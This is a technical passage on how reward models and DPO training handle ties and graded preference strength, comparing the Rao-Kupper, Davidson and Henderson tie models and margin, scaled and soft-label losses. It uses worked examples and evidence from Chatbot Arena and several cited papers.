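With the earlier rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for the careful answer, the bare name and "Jacob Zuma", and with δ_2 and δ_3 both set to 1, the seven possible groups have a total weight of 22.67. The careful answer and the bare name together have a weight of e^1.5, or 4.48, so they tie for first place with probability 0.198, leaving "Jacob Zuma" last. The probability that the careful answer comes first, the bare name second and "Jacob Zuma" third is 0.165. The probability that the careful answer comes first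 and the other two tie is 0.100.

The parameters are easiest to interpret when all three responses are equally good. The probability of a three-way tie is then δ_3 / (3 + 3δ_2 + δ_3), or 1/7 in this example. When there is no three-way tie, the probability of a two-way tie is δ_2 / (1 + δ_2), or 1/2.

As in the Plackett-Luce model, the gradient is the observed share minus the expected share, but tied winners split the win equally. If A and B tie for first, each has an observed share of 0.5. The expected shares were 0.525 for A, 0.295 for B and 0.180 for C, so training moves the rewards by −0.025, +0.205 and −0.180. A's reward falls slightly, even though A tied for first, because its observed share is below its expected share.

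Splitting the win equally among tied items also relates the fitted rewards to points in a league table. Firth and colleagues give 6 points for an outright win among three items, 3 each for a two-way tie and 2 each for a three-way tie. If every set of three meets equally often and each item has its own reward, the fitted rewards rank the items in the same order as their points, whatever the tie parameters are. In a made-up tournament of four players, the totals were 5, 11, 5 and 3, and the model's expected totals matched them exactly.

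A drawback is that the number of possible groups grows quickly, from 15 for four responses to 511 for nine. Firth and colleagues avoid adding up the weights by fitting an equivalent log-linear model with standard software. For a neural reward model, the sum over groups of a given size is an elementary symmetric polynomial, which a short recursion computes without listing the groups. For nine responses, this takes a few hundred multiplications at the first stage, which is negligible compared with running the network.

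Henderson instead models ties by giving each response its own biased coin. All the coins are flipped together repeatedly, and responses rank by how soon their coin first lands heads. Responses tie if their coins first land heads on the same flip. If the chances of heads are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 for A, B and C, then A and B tie ahead of C with probability 0.24 / 0.84, or 0.286. As all the chances shrink towards zero in fixed proportion, ties disappear and the model approaches Plackett-Luce.

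This model has no separate tie parameter. Two responses with a 0.9 chance of heads tie 82% of the time, while two with a 0.1 chance tie 5% of the time. If we take the log-odds of heads as the reward, the odds of winning to losing are still e^d, but adding a constant to both rewards changes how often they tie. Ties would therefore carry information about the absolute level of reward, which can't be inferred from wins and losses alone. That would be useful if annotators do declare ties more often between two excellent answers than between two poor ones. Otherwise, the model would turn a difference in tie rates into a false difference in quality.

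### Fit to chatbot votes

The largest test of the two models uses data from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare the answers of two chatbots. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted both models to about 1.37 million of these comparisons, of which 20.4% were ties. The data cover 3,455 pairs of chatbots, drawn from 129 in total. Both models give each chatbot a single score, whereas a reward model scores every response.

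With one tie parameter each, the Rao-Kupper model fits slightly better than the Davidson model, with an average loss per comparison of 1.0095 against 1.0100. Always predicting the overall shares of wins, losses and ties would give a loss of about 1.05. The difference between the models is unlikely to be chance, because over so many comparisons it adds up to several hundred units of log-likelihood. It is still tiny, since the typical probability given to the actual outcome was 36.44% for Rao-Kupper and 36.42% for Davidson.

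Neither model predicts ties well for individual pairs of chatbots, because a single tie parameter can't describe pairs that tie unusually often or rarely. Ameli and colleagues therefore give each pair its own parameter. Estimating all 3,455 separately would risk overfitting, so they compute each one as a weighted sum of a few numbers per chatbot, with fixed weights. The table shows the effect. The tie error is the typical difference between a pair's predicted and actual number of ties, with more weight on pairs that met often. For the held-out test, Ameli and colleagues refitted the models to 90% of the data, so the tie errors from that test aren't on the same scale as the others.

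| Tie parameters | Loss: Rao-Kupper / Davidson | Tie error on the fitted data | Tie error on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0095 / 1.0100 | 103.5 / 109.8 | 67.4 / 70.0 |
| 129 | 1.0106 / 1.0077 | 99.2 / 90.1 | 74.3 / 42.7 |
| 1,290 | 1.0055 / 1.0057 | 23.1 / 25.7 | 32.1 / 31.4 |
| 2,580 | 1.0050 / 1.0052 | 16.8 / 17.2 | 66.4 / 73.4 |

Using ten numbers per chatbot cuts the held-out tie error by about half. With twenty, the model fits the original data even better but clearly overfits, and the held-out error returns to roughly where it started. The paper claims to fit ties two orders of magnitude better. By this measure, the error on the original data falls about sixfold, and the larger claim seems to rest on each chatbot's overall rates of wins, losses and ties.

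With 129 parameters, the Davidson model fits clearly better than the Rao-Kupper model. Ameli and colleagues write that more tie factors consistently improve the fit, but the Rao-Kupper model fits worse here than it did with a single parameter. The likely reason is that the larger model doesn't contain the smaller one as a special case. Its fixed weights vary from chatbot to chatbot, so one number per chatbot can't reproduce a constant threshold. With ten or twenty numbers per chatbot, the two families again fit almost equally well.

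The choice of tie model hardly changes the order of the chatbots. Ameli and colleagues compared 30 models, including plain Bradley-Terry models, and any two of the resulting rankings had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.96, meaning they ordered about 98% or more of chatbot pairs the same way. The remaining differences came mainly from whether a model allowed the chatbots' performances to be correlated.

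A poor tie parameter does more harm in a reward model, because reinforcement learning uses the size of each reward gap. Suppose annotators declare ties on 80% of comparisons between two kinds of answer, perhaps because the prompts are dull, and prefer A with odds of 2.72 to 1 on the rest. By Davidson's reasoning, the gap is 1. But a model with a shared δ of 2 predicts ties on less than half of such comparisons, and training can fit the extra ties only by moving the rewards closer together, which reduces the gap to 0.37. A developer could let the network predict δ from the prompt, but this risks the same overfitting that Ameli and colleagues found with twenty numbers per chatbot.

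## What a tie means, and what happens when it is dropped, split or modelled

Both tie models treat a tie as evidence that two rewards are close. Annotators may declare one for other reasons, as two pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference dataset suggest. In one, a user wants help with a running routine, and each response asks a short question about what the user has in mind. In the other, a user asks about the themes of *Oliver Twist*. One response lists themes but breaks off mid-sentence, and the other rambles about poverty and homelessness.

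Liu and colleagues, who added Rao-Kupper ties to reward training, present both pairs as likely ties because the average gap between the two responses' scores, across ten reward models from another team, was almost exactly zero. An annotator might well call the running responses equally good, but the *Oliver Twist* responses are more likely to seem equally bad or too different to compare. An average gap of zero also doesn't show that anyone would have declared a tie, because annotators with firm but evenly divided opinions would produce the same gap.

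### Reasons for declaring a tie

| Reason | What the tie implies about the rewards |
|---|---|
| Equal quality | The gap is zero |
| A difference too small to notice | The gap is small, in an unknown direction |
| Merits that don't compare | No single gap describes the judgement |
| Both responses are bad | Both rewards are low, and the gap may or may not be zero |
| No effort | Nothing |

The Rao-Kupper threshold describes a difference too small to notice. Ties between answers with incomparable merits are harder to fit into any model with one reward per response. Suppose one answer is more accurate, another is easier to read, and an annotator can't choose between them. The accurate answer is then improved enough that the annotator easily prefers the new version to the old, but still can't choose between the new version and the readable answer. If the same would happen when the readable answer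 is improved by a similar amount instead, a single reward with a fixed threshold can't explain the judgements. Under that model, apart from noise, an improvement larger than the threshold would break the tie in at least one of the two cases.

An annotator who calls both responses bad is judging the level of their rewards, which pairwise models can't learn. Some platforms record this judgement separately from ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026), a study of how many votes it takes to compare two models, describes a code-generation platform with one option for a tie and another for "Both Bad". Lee excludes both kinds of vote from the analysis.

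Careless ties shrink the learned gap most when the true gap is large. Suppose nine-tenths of annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model and call equally good responses a tie half the time, while the rest declare a tie on every pair. A developer who fits the model with the correct threshold will learn a gap of 0.87 where the true gap is 1, and 2.40 where it is 3. Discarding all ties would remove the careless labels, but it can also distort the gaps.

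### What forced choice hides

Under forced choice, none of these reasons appears in the data. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much a developer could still infer. In their model, each annotator has stable tastes but may waver, and each underlying judgement is one of three: A is better, B is better, or neither, which covers ties, abstentions, refusals and incomparable merits. An annotator with no preference who has to choose picks A or B with equal probability.

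Three quantities describe the judgements on one pair of responses. The average preference, μ, is the share of annotators who prefer A minus the share who prefer B. The share with no preference is α. Persistent disagreement, τ, measures how much annotators' stable tastes differ. It is the variance of annotators' long-run average judgements, where a preference for A counts as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0.

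Forced choices from anonymous annotators reveal only μ, because A wins with probability (1 + μ)/2. The other two quantities can take any non-negative values that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

If A wins 70% of the time, μ is 0.4, and up to 60% of the judgements could have come from people with no preference. The table shows three populations that would each produce this result.

| Population | No preference | Two annotators disagree | One annotator disagrees with own earlier choice |
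|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers and picks A 70% of the time | 0% | 42% | 42% |
| 70% always prefer A and 30% always prefer B | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always prefer A and 60% flip a coin | 60% | 42% | 30% |

A developer might want to respond differently to each population. If annotators waver, the developer needs more labels to average out the noise. A stable split might justify training a separate reward model for each group, and widespread indifference suggests that a model can learn little from the pair.

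Saravanan and colleagues show which extra data would tell these cases apart. Asking the same annotators the same questions again reveals τ, because the difference between the last two columns of the table is always τ/2. Offering a "neither" option reveals α. Each method leaves the other quantity unknown, so a developer needs both. Repeating questions works only if annotators judge afresh each time. Annotators who repeat their first answer from memory will look more settled than they are.

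In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues tested a rule for choosing whether to average out noise, personalize or ask for more information. The rule used 512 forced choices per question and up to 64 judgements of each additional kind. With forced choices alone it did little better than chance, and it reliably identified all three cases only when the data included both repeats and a "neither" option. The simulated annotators followed the model exactly, so the results check the mathematics but don't show how people behave. Preference datasets also rarely have hundreds of judgements on one pair, so a developer would have to pool similar pairs.

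### Dropping and splitting ties

A developer whose dataset contains ties can keep the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and either drop the ties or split them by giving each response half a win. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), a paper on training simulated environments from human comparisons, describes the usual way to split ties, which is to label a preference 0 or 1 and a tie 0.5. Picking the winner of each tied pair at random gives the same loss on average as splitting, but with more noise.

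Suppose the true gap between A and B is 1 and equally good responses tie half the time. Under the Rao-Kupper model, dropping the ties leaves A with the odds of 4.35 to 1 calculated earlier, so the fitted gap is log 4.35, or 1.47. Splitting the ties adds half of the 41.5% that are ties to A's 47.5% of outright wins, for a total of 68.3% and a fitted gap of 0.77. Under the Davidson model, dropping the ties gives the correct gap of 1.00, and splitting them gives 0.50.

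The next table repeats the calculation for other tie rates, always with a true gap of 1.

| Tie rate for equal responses | Rao-Kupper: dropped | Rao-Kupper: split | Davidson: dropped | Davidson: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.19 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1.47 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 1.78 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Let t be the tie rate for equal responses. Under the Rao-Kupper model, in which annotators declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold, dropping ties multiplies a small gap by 1 + t. Splitting them multiplies it by 1 − t², so splitting is nearly harmless when ties are rare. Under the Davidson model, dropping ties leaves a small gap unchanged, while splitting them multiplies it by 1 − t.

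If tie rates are similar across the data, most of this distortion is a change of scale. With Rao-Kupper annotators and t at 50%, dropping the ties turns a gap of 1 into 1.47 and a gap of 3 into 3.98, which is 1.33 times its true value. Tuning the penalty strength β can correct for most of that, but not for tie rates that vary between kinds of prompt. If annotators declare ties on a fifth of equally good pairs of coding answers but four-fifths of equally good pairs of greetings, splitting the ties turns a true gap of 1 into 0.96 for code and 0.39 for greetings under the Rao-Kupper model.

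Modelling the ties recovers the gap of 1 exactly if the developer chooses the right model and tie parameter. With t at 50%, fitting the Davidson model to Rao-Kupper annotators gives a gap of 1.54, as in the previous section, and fitting the Rao-Kupper model to Davidson annotators gives 0.66. These errors are about as large as those from dropping or splitting ties. A tie model therefore improves on the simpler methods only if it describes the annotators reasonably well.

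### Do annotators flip a coin?

Most preference datasets use forced choice and have no ties to drop or model. Liu and colleagues argue that such data still understate the gaps. They assume that annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model and pick a winner at random whenever they would have declared a tie, which makes forced choice equivalent to splitting. With ν = e^α for the threshold α, a true gap of d becomes

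fitted gap = d + log { [ 2ν + (1 + ν²) e^(−d) ] / [ 1 + ν² + 2ν e^(−d) ] }

The second term always has the opposite sign to d, so the fitted gap is too small. The error is at most log[(1 + ν²)/(2ν)], which is 0.51 when equal responses tie half the time (ν = 3) and 0.08 when they tie a fifth of the time (ν = 1.5).

This result assumes that annotators who would have declared a tie flip a coin when forced to choose. In the Rao-Kupper model, however, these annotators still perceive a difference smaller than the threshold, and they could base their choice on it. A then wins whenever the perceived gap is above zero, exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the bias disappears. If annotators follow the perceived difference on half of the would-be ties and flip a coin on the rest, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.88.

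A developer could test whether annotators who declare a tie would flip a coin or follow a faint impression by asking them to choose anyway. If they flip a coin, each response wins half of these choices. If they follow a faint impression, the better response wins 62% at a gap of 1 and 69% at a gap of 2. A separate group of annotators could establish which response is better. Liu and colleagues and Saravanan and colleagues both assume a fair coin flip, but neither group tests this assumption on people.

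Annotators might also settle would-be ties by something irrelevant, such as length. Suppose two equally good responses would tie half the time, and annotators who are forced to choose always pick the longer one in those cases. The longer response then wins 75% of the time, and the reward model learns a reward gap of 1.10 in its favour because of length alone. This would be a worse error than shrinkage, because optimization could raise the reward just by making responses longer.

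Liu and colleagues also propose a correction for forced-choice data. At each training step, it takes the reward model's current gap, uses the formula to calculate the true gap that would have shrunk to that value, and puts this larger gap into the Bradley-Terry loss. As printed, the correction shrinks the model's gap further instead of restoring the true one, because training adjusts the gap in the loss until it matches the observed choices. With ν = 3 and a true gap of 1, the enlarged gap settles at 0.77 and the model's own gap at 0.58. To recover the true gap, the shrunken version of the model's gap would have to go into the loss.

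They nevertheless report improvements from the correction. On HH-RLHF, a 160-million-parameter language model ordered 60.4% of test pairs correctly at ν = 5, compared with 53.3% for ordinary DPO. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and neither version of the correction changes the order that a perfectly fitted model would learn, so the gain probably comes from a side effect on training, such as a change in how strongly each pair affects the model's updates. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the corrected version's answers beat those of ordinary DPO in 56% of comparisons under one judge model and 54% under another, excluding ties.

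### How much information a tie option adds

The coin flip also determines how much a developer gains by offering a tie option. The table gives the Fisher information that one judgement provides about the gap, assuming that the tie parameter is known and that equal responses are judged tied 50% of the time. The forced-choice values are for annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same gap.

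| True gap | Forced choice | Rao-Kupper, all judgements | Rao-Kupper, ties dropped | Davidson, all judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.273 | 0.178 | 0.118 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.063 | 0.098 |

If annotators have a threshold, the tie option adds information, but the developer has to use the ties to get the full benefit. At a gap of 1, ties carry about a third of the information, and dropping them leaves less than forced choice would have provided.

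Under the Davidson model, the tie option loses information at all three gaps, and half of it when the responses are equal. This follows from Luce's axiom, under which removing the tie option leaves the odds between A and B unchanged, so every tie is a judgement that would otherwise have gone to A or B with informative odds. But if annotators who would have chosen a tie flip a coin when forced to choose, forced choice gives information of only 0.141 at a gap of 0 for Rao-Kupper annotators and 0.063 for Davidson annotators. The tie option then doubles the information in both cases.

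Lee claims that including ties "can only reduce the effective information per judgment". This is right for nearly equal responses if we count only the judgements the developer keeps. At a gap of 0 in the Rao-Kupper model, a decisive judgement gives information of 0.56, twice the average over all judgements. But annotators also spent time on the ties, and dropping them adds no information to the full set of judgements collected. The claim fails for larger gaps. At a gap of 2, a decisive judgement gives only 0.084, because A nearly always wins, while the average judgement with ties included gives 0.208. Lee wants to detect which of two models is better, and decisive votes are well suited to that, but a reward model also has to learn how much better one response is than another.

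### Ties in chatbot votes

In Lee's data from Chatbot Arena, the median tie rate is 11.4% among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes. It rises to 21.1% among evenly matched pairs, in which neither chatbot won more than 60% of the decisive votes. The tie rate tends to fall as the winner's lead grows (the correlation is −0.575), so many of these ties seem to reflect small differences. The correlation is only moderate, though, so some ties may have other causes.

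At a tie rate of 21%, the choice between dropping and splitting ties matters less than in the examples at 50%. For Rao-Kupper annotators, dropping ties would stretch small gaps by 21%, and splitting them would shrink those gaps by about 4%. For Davidson annotators, dropping ties would not distort small gaps, and splitting them would shrink those gaps by 21%. But these figures are averages over many prompts, and some kinds of prompt may have much higher tie rates.

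Lee compares three ways of handling ties, using a pair of chatbots more evenly matched than 90% of pairs. When Lee drops the ties, the better chatbot's win rate is 13.3 percentage points above 50%. This margin falls to 10.5 points if each tie counts as half a vote for each side, and to 9.3 points if ties always count against the same chatbot. Lee calculates that a study would need 186, 300 and 385 judgements respectively to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

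The increase from 186 to 300 overstates how many extra judgements half-votes require. A tie rate of 21% would produce the drop from 13.3 to 10.5 points, but half-votes also vary less than full votes, and Lee doesn't account for this. At that tie rate, a study that drops ties needs about 235 judgements to obtain 186 decisive votes, and a study that counts ties as half-votes needs about the same number.

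### Training on ties

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of adding ties to DPO training. They had no large dataset of human ties, so they constructed their own. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence with a language model and scored them against a reference translation using BLEURT, an automatic metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear preference pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 for French to English. For summarization, they trained a DPO model on human preferences and treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as a tie. These ties made up about 15% of the data.

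Developers usually leave tied pairs out of the training data. Chen and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar responses, while those of Qwen2 kept only the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. Their experiments support this practice for ordinary DPO. When they added tied pairs and labelled the slightly higher-scoring response as the winner, performance on all three tasks fell at nearly every distance from the reference model. The trained model also stayed closer to the reference model.

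The same tied pairs did not cause this harm when models were trained with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson loss. These models performed about as well on the task as models trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, with a smaller KL divergence from the reference model. They performed better at equal divergence, so a stronger penalty β does not fully explain the benefit.

The smaller divergence follows from how DPO defines the reward. A gap of zero means that training hasn't changed the odds between the two responses, so training on a tie pushes the language model to keep the reference model's odds. Ordinary DPO can't use a tied pair this way when the label names a winner. Chen and colleagues measured the resulting gaps on new translations, with β at 0.1. The table gives each average gap with its standard deviation, and shows how often two classification rules correctly separated clear pairs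 from tied ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Training | Gap on clear pairs | Gap on tied pairs | Rao-Kupper rule | Davidson rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 60.1% | 65.3% |
| DPO, with ties | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| Rao-Kupper loss, with ties | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 73.1% | |
| Davidson loss, with ties | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 | | 73.8% |

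After training on clear pairs alone, the model gave very different rewards to translations with almost the same score. The average reward gap on tied pairs was close to zero only because positive and negative gaps cancelled out. With ties dropped, nothing in training kept these gaps small. With the settings in this experiment, a pair counts as tied when the gap is below 0.85 under the Rao-Kupper rule, or below 1.39 under the Davidson rule. The gaps on tied pairs had a spread of 13.2, which is why the clear-pairs model recognized few ties.

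BLEURT both selected the translation pairs and scored the final translations, and all runs used a single random seed. A tie in this data also means only that a machine gave two translations nearly equal scores, which is one of several possible meanings. Chen and colleagues say the next step would be to ask annotators to identify ties themselves.

Liu and colleagues used two language models to look for ties in HH-RLHF, which has more than 160,000 pairs. Llama 3 70B found 847 (about 0.5%) and Qwen2 72B found 3,553 (about 2%). Both shares are far below the tie rates in Chatbot Arena, so either the models were much less likely than people to call two responses equal, or the question they answered was stricter. Liu and colleagues asked them whether the responses were "equally good", which might exclude two bad ones.

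They then trained a model with the Rao-Kupper loss and compared it with ordinary DPO, using one language model to label ties and the other to judge the results. The Rao-Kupper version won more often as the share of ties rose, and its advantage was clearest when all the training pairs were ties. In that case, ordinary DPO learned from human choices between responses that the labelling model considered equal, while the Rao-Kupper version learned to keep the odds between them the same as the reference model's. The comparison therefore mainly shows that training on forced winners for tied pairs can make a language model worse.

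Liu and colleagues measured the bias in the gaps more directly in a separate simulation. They generated a random reward function and Rao-Kupper judgements, then trained one network with the tie loss and another with random winners for the ties. The tie loss reduced the average error in the gaps by 0.021 at ν = 2 and 0.035 at ν = 10. The direction agrees with the theory, but the improvements are small compared with the theoretical limits on the bias, which are 0.22 and 1.62 respectively.

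### Ties against spurious cues

Ties can also correct what a reward model has learned from clear preferences. A model may learn to reward a spurious cue, a feature such as length that predicts annotators' choices without making a response better. *Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a reward model for generated video. The data included 30,000 hard pairs, in which both videos came from the same generator and were difficult to tell apart, and 12,000 easy pairs, in which one video was real and the other generated. From the easy pairs, the model learned to spot superficial signs of artificial video, which made it less sensitive to the finer differences in the hard pairs.

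Cheng and colleagues trained their reward model with the Rao-Kupper loss, a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that allows for ties. They blame this loss for continually widening the score gaps on easy pairs. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss does the same, though the Rao-Kupper version keeps widening them for longer. To limit this, they stop training on an easy pair once its gap exceeds a running average of the gaps on hard pairs. However, the loss printed in the paper has no tie term, and the 11% improvement in accuracy they report over an existing video reward model comes from the whole system, so it doesn't show what the ties contributed.

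*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses ties to reduce a model's reliance on spurious cues. It builds on an earlier paper led by Moya, which identified two ways that DPO comes to rely on such a cue. The cue may predict the winner directly, as when annotators tend to pick longer responses, or it may accompany real quality, as when accurate responses tend to be longer. Both are properties of the pairs themselves, so even unlimited data from the same source wouldn't remove the reliance.

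In this work, a tie is a pair of responses that are equally good but differ in the spurious cue. To make one, the researchers rewrite a preferred response, for example to change its length, while trying to preserve its quality. They then label one of the two versions the winner, each with equal probability. Within these pairs, the cue is therefore not linked to quality and doesn't predict the winner.

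Suppose a reward model can recognize only which response is longer, and the longer one wins 73% of the training pairs. The model learns to score the longer response 1 point higher. If the developer adds an equal number of ties between long and short versions, and each tie counts as half a win, the longer response wins 62% of all pairs and the gap falls to 0.47. With nine ties for every ordinary pair, it falls to 0.09. A model that can also recognize accuracy would fare better, because it could explain the ordinary pairs by putting more weight on accuracy, which the ties wouldn't penalize.

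Many ties have little effect because the model already scores both versions almost equally. For a tie with a random winner, the average push of the score gap towards zero is ½ · tanh(|gap|/2), which is 0.38 at a gap of 2, only 0.025 at a gap of 0.1, and zero when the scores are equal. Moya and colleagues therefore look for the ties that would most reduce reliance on the cue.

The analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. The predicted effect of a tie is then the strength of its push multiplied by how well that push opposes the model's current spurious reliance after training has readjusted the other weights. The second factor can be negative, so some ties make the reliance worse. As long as the added ties have little total weight, their effects add up, so the best set contains the ties with the largest predicted reductions. Calculating these predictions for a language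 model takes a lot of compute and requires some way to measure the spurious reliance.

Choosing the ties with the largest reward gaps, in either direction, takes less computation. Moya and colleagues prove that no other method that uses only the gaps does better on average if the differences in the cue follow a normal distribution with the same correlations as in the original data. They report that in simple linear models, neural networks and large language models, both methods needed fewer ties than random selection to reduce spurious reliance by a similar amount.

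Choosing pairs by gap size is safe only if they really are ties. If a rewrite has accidentally damaged a response, the reward model may correctly give that pair a large gap, and the method will tend to select it. The risk would be greater with ties declared by annotators, because a large gap could come from a spurious cue or just as easily from an annotator who didn't read the responses.

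## Margins, weights and soft labels: putting stated strength into the loss

A tie indicates a small reward gap. Annotators can also report a large gap if they have a graded scale. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to pick the better of two responses and then grade it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure.

According to Lambert's book on RLHF, developers most often discard grades of preference strength and keep only the winner. Those who use the grades can subtract a margin from the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry loss, multiply the loss by a weight, or replace the hard win with a target probability, called a soft label.

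### The three losses and their gradients

Write d for the winner's reward minus the loser's. The losses are

margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

scaled loss = −w · log σ(d)

soft-label loss = −q · log σ(d) − (1 − q) · log σ(−d)

The margin m, the weight w and the soft label q all rise with the grade. The Llama 2 team introduced the margin loss for reward models, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues introduced the scaled loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) multiplies the margin by a tunable coefficient, which makes sense because a grade has no natural size in units of reward. It also describes a reward model trained on soft labels, with collected preference probabilities as the targets.

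For example, a developer might use a margin m or weight w of 3 for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better", or soft labels q of 0.95 and 0.75. The negative derivative of the loss with respect to the reward gap d is then σ(m − d) for the margin loss, w · σ(−d) for the scaled loss and q − σ(d) for the soft-label loss. The table gives these values for a "significantly better" label.

| Current gap | Bradley-Terry | Margin | Scaled | Soft label |
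|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +0.88 | +0.99 | +2.64 | +0.83 |
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.95 | +1.50 | +0.45 |
| 2 | +0.12 | +0.73 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| 4 | +0.02 | +0.27 | +0.05 | −0.03 |

The margin loss continues to have a substantial gradient well after the model ranks the pair correctly. At a reward gap of 2, its gradient is six times that of the plain loss. The scaled loss triples the gradient at every gap, so it adds most where the model ranks the pair incorrectly.

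Only the soft-label loss can narrow the gap between the two rewards. For a single comparison, it is lowest at a gap of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, when the label is 0.95, and at 1.10 when the label is 0.75. Above that point it narrows the gap, while the other losses keep falling as the gap grows. If the gap is 4 and an annotator says "slightly better", the margin loss still widens it a little, and the soft-label loss narrows it.

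### One pair under each loss

Suppose 80% of annotators call A significantly better than B, and the other 20% call B slightly better than A. Here d is A's reward minus B's. Plain Bradley-Terry training ignores the grades and learns a gap of log 4, or 1.39. For the other losses, the best gap is where the pushes from the two groups balance:

- Margin: 0.8 · σ(3 − d) = 0.2 · σ(1 + d), which gives d = 4.11.
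- Scaled: 0.8 · 3 · σ(−d) = 0.2 · 1 · σ(d), so the odds are 12 to 1 and d = 2.48.
- Soft label: the average label for A is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.81, so d = log(0.81/0.19) = 1.45.

The next table changes the grades and then the shares.

| Prefer A | Prefer B | Bradley-Terry | Margin | Scaled | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, significantly | 20%, slightly | 1.39 | 4.11 | 2.48 | 1.45 |
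| 80%, significantly | 20%, significantly | 1.39 | 4.10 | 1.39 | 1.21 |
| 80%, slightly | 20%, slightly | 1.39 | 2.15 | 1.39 | 0.62 |
| 80%, slightly | 20%, significantly | 1.39 | 2.11 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 98%, slightly | 2%, slightly | 3.89 | 4.87 | 3.89 | 1.05 |
| 70%, significantly | 30%, significantly | 0.85 | 3.29 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Under the margin loss, the fitted gap depends mostly on the majority's grade. When the margin is large, the gap is close to the majority's margin plus log(odds − 1), where the odds are those of preferring A. The strength of the minority's disagreement then has little effect.

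In the scaled loss, each annotator's vote counts in proportion to the weight of the grade they chose. If everyone uses the same grade, the weights cancel and don't change the gap. But when grades differ, a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones. If 60% call A slightly better and 40% call B significantly better, the scaled loss puts B ahead by 0.69 and the soft-label loss puts B ahead by 0.12, while the margin loss leaves A ahead by 0.40. A developer may welcome this reversal if the reward is meant to reflect how much people care, but not if it is meant to predict their choices.

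The last two rows show the earlier examples of a trivial spelling mistake and a 70 to 30 split among people who feel strongly. None of the losses gives the second pair the larger gap. The soft labels come closest, because they cap the gap for a unanimous "slightly better" at 1.10.

### Which gaps still give choice probabilities

In the Bradley-Terry model, σ(d) is the share of annotators who prefer A. In the 80/20 example, the plain loss gives the correct 80%. The margin loss gives 98.4%, the scaled loss 92.3% and the soft-label loss 81%.

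The soft-label result is close only because these labels happen to average 0.81. A soft-label model fits the average label, so its output is a choice probability only if the labels for each pair average to the share of annotators who prefer A. When all the annotators in an 80/20 split say "slightly better", the average label is 0.65 and the model understates the agreement. One annotator's label of 0.95 amounts to a forecast that 95% of annotators would make the same choice, but people who grade the difference in quality may not intend such a forecast.

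Soft labels also make training less noisy if they are unbiased. A label between 0 and 1 never varies more than a hard label with the same average. In the 80/20 example, the soft labels have a variance of 0.078, compared with 0.16 for hard wins and losses, so each graded judgement would be worth about two ungraded ones. This is the main statistical argument for soft labels, and it depends entirely on assigning the right number to each grade.

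A model trained with the scaled loss outputs a choice probability only when annotators who prefer A and those who prefer B use the strength grades equally. Otherwise it outputs A's share of a vote weighted by those grades. The output of a model trained with the margin loss has no such interpretation, and the tie models show why.

### A margin is a tie threshold without the ties

In the Rao-Kupper model with tie threshold α, A wins with probability σ(d − α). The negative logarithm of this probability is exactly the margin loss with m = α. Unlike a margin loss on forced choices, the full Rao-Kupper likelihood also has a term for ties, which pulls the rewards together.

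Without a tie outcome, the probabilities don't sum to 1. With a margin of 3 and equal rewards, each response has a 4.7% probability of winning, and the missing 90.5% would be the probability of a tie. Forced-choice data contain no ties to balance the wins, so the model can fit the data only by spreading the rewards far apart.

Suppose annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model with a threshold of 1.10 and the true gap is 1. Fitting the full likelihood recovers the gap. If the ties are dropped, the plain loss gives 1.47, as calculated earlier, and keeping the threshold as a margin gives 2.35, so correcting for a threshold makes the error worse when the ties are missing.

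Margins that vary with the grade add another problem. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that a margin loss models the chance that a perceived gap exceeds some amount, not the chance that an annotator picks a particular grade. If the margin is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "significantly better", a perceived gap of 4 counts towards both. This may be right for the top grade, which has nothing above it, but "slightly better" should also have an upper limit. An ordered model with thresholds between the grades would provide one.

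### What inflated gaps do to the language model

The ideal language model multiplies the reference odds of A over B by exp(d/β), so inflated gaps make it more one-sided. If the reference model is equally likely to produce either response, the four losses lead to these shares for A in the 80/20 example:

| Penalty strength β | Bradley-Terry | Margin | Scaled | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 98.4% | 92.3% | 81.0% |
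| 0.5 | 94.1% | 99.97% | 99.3% | 94.8% |

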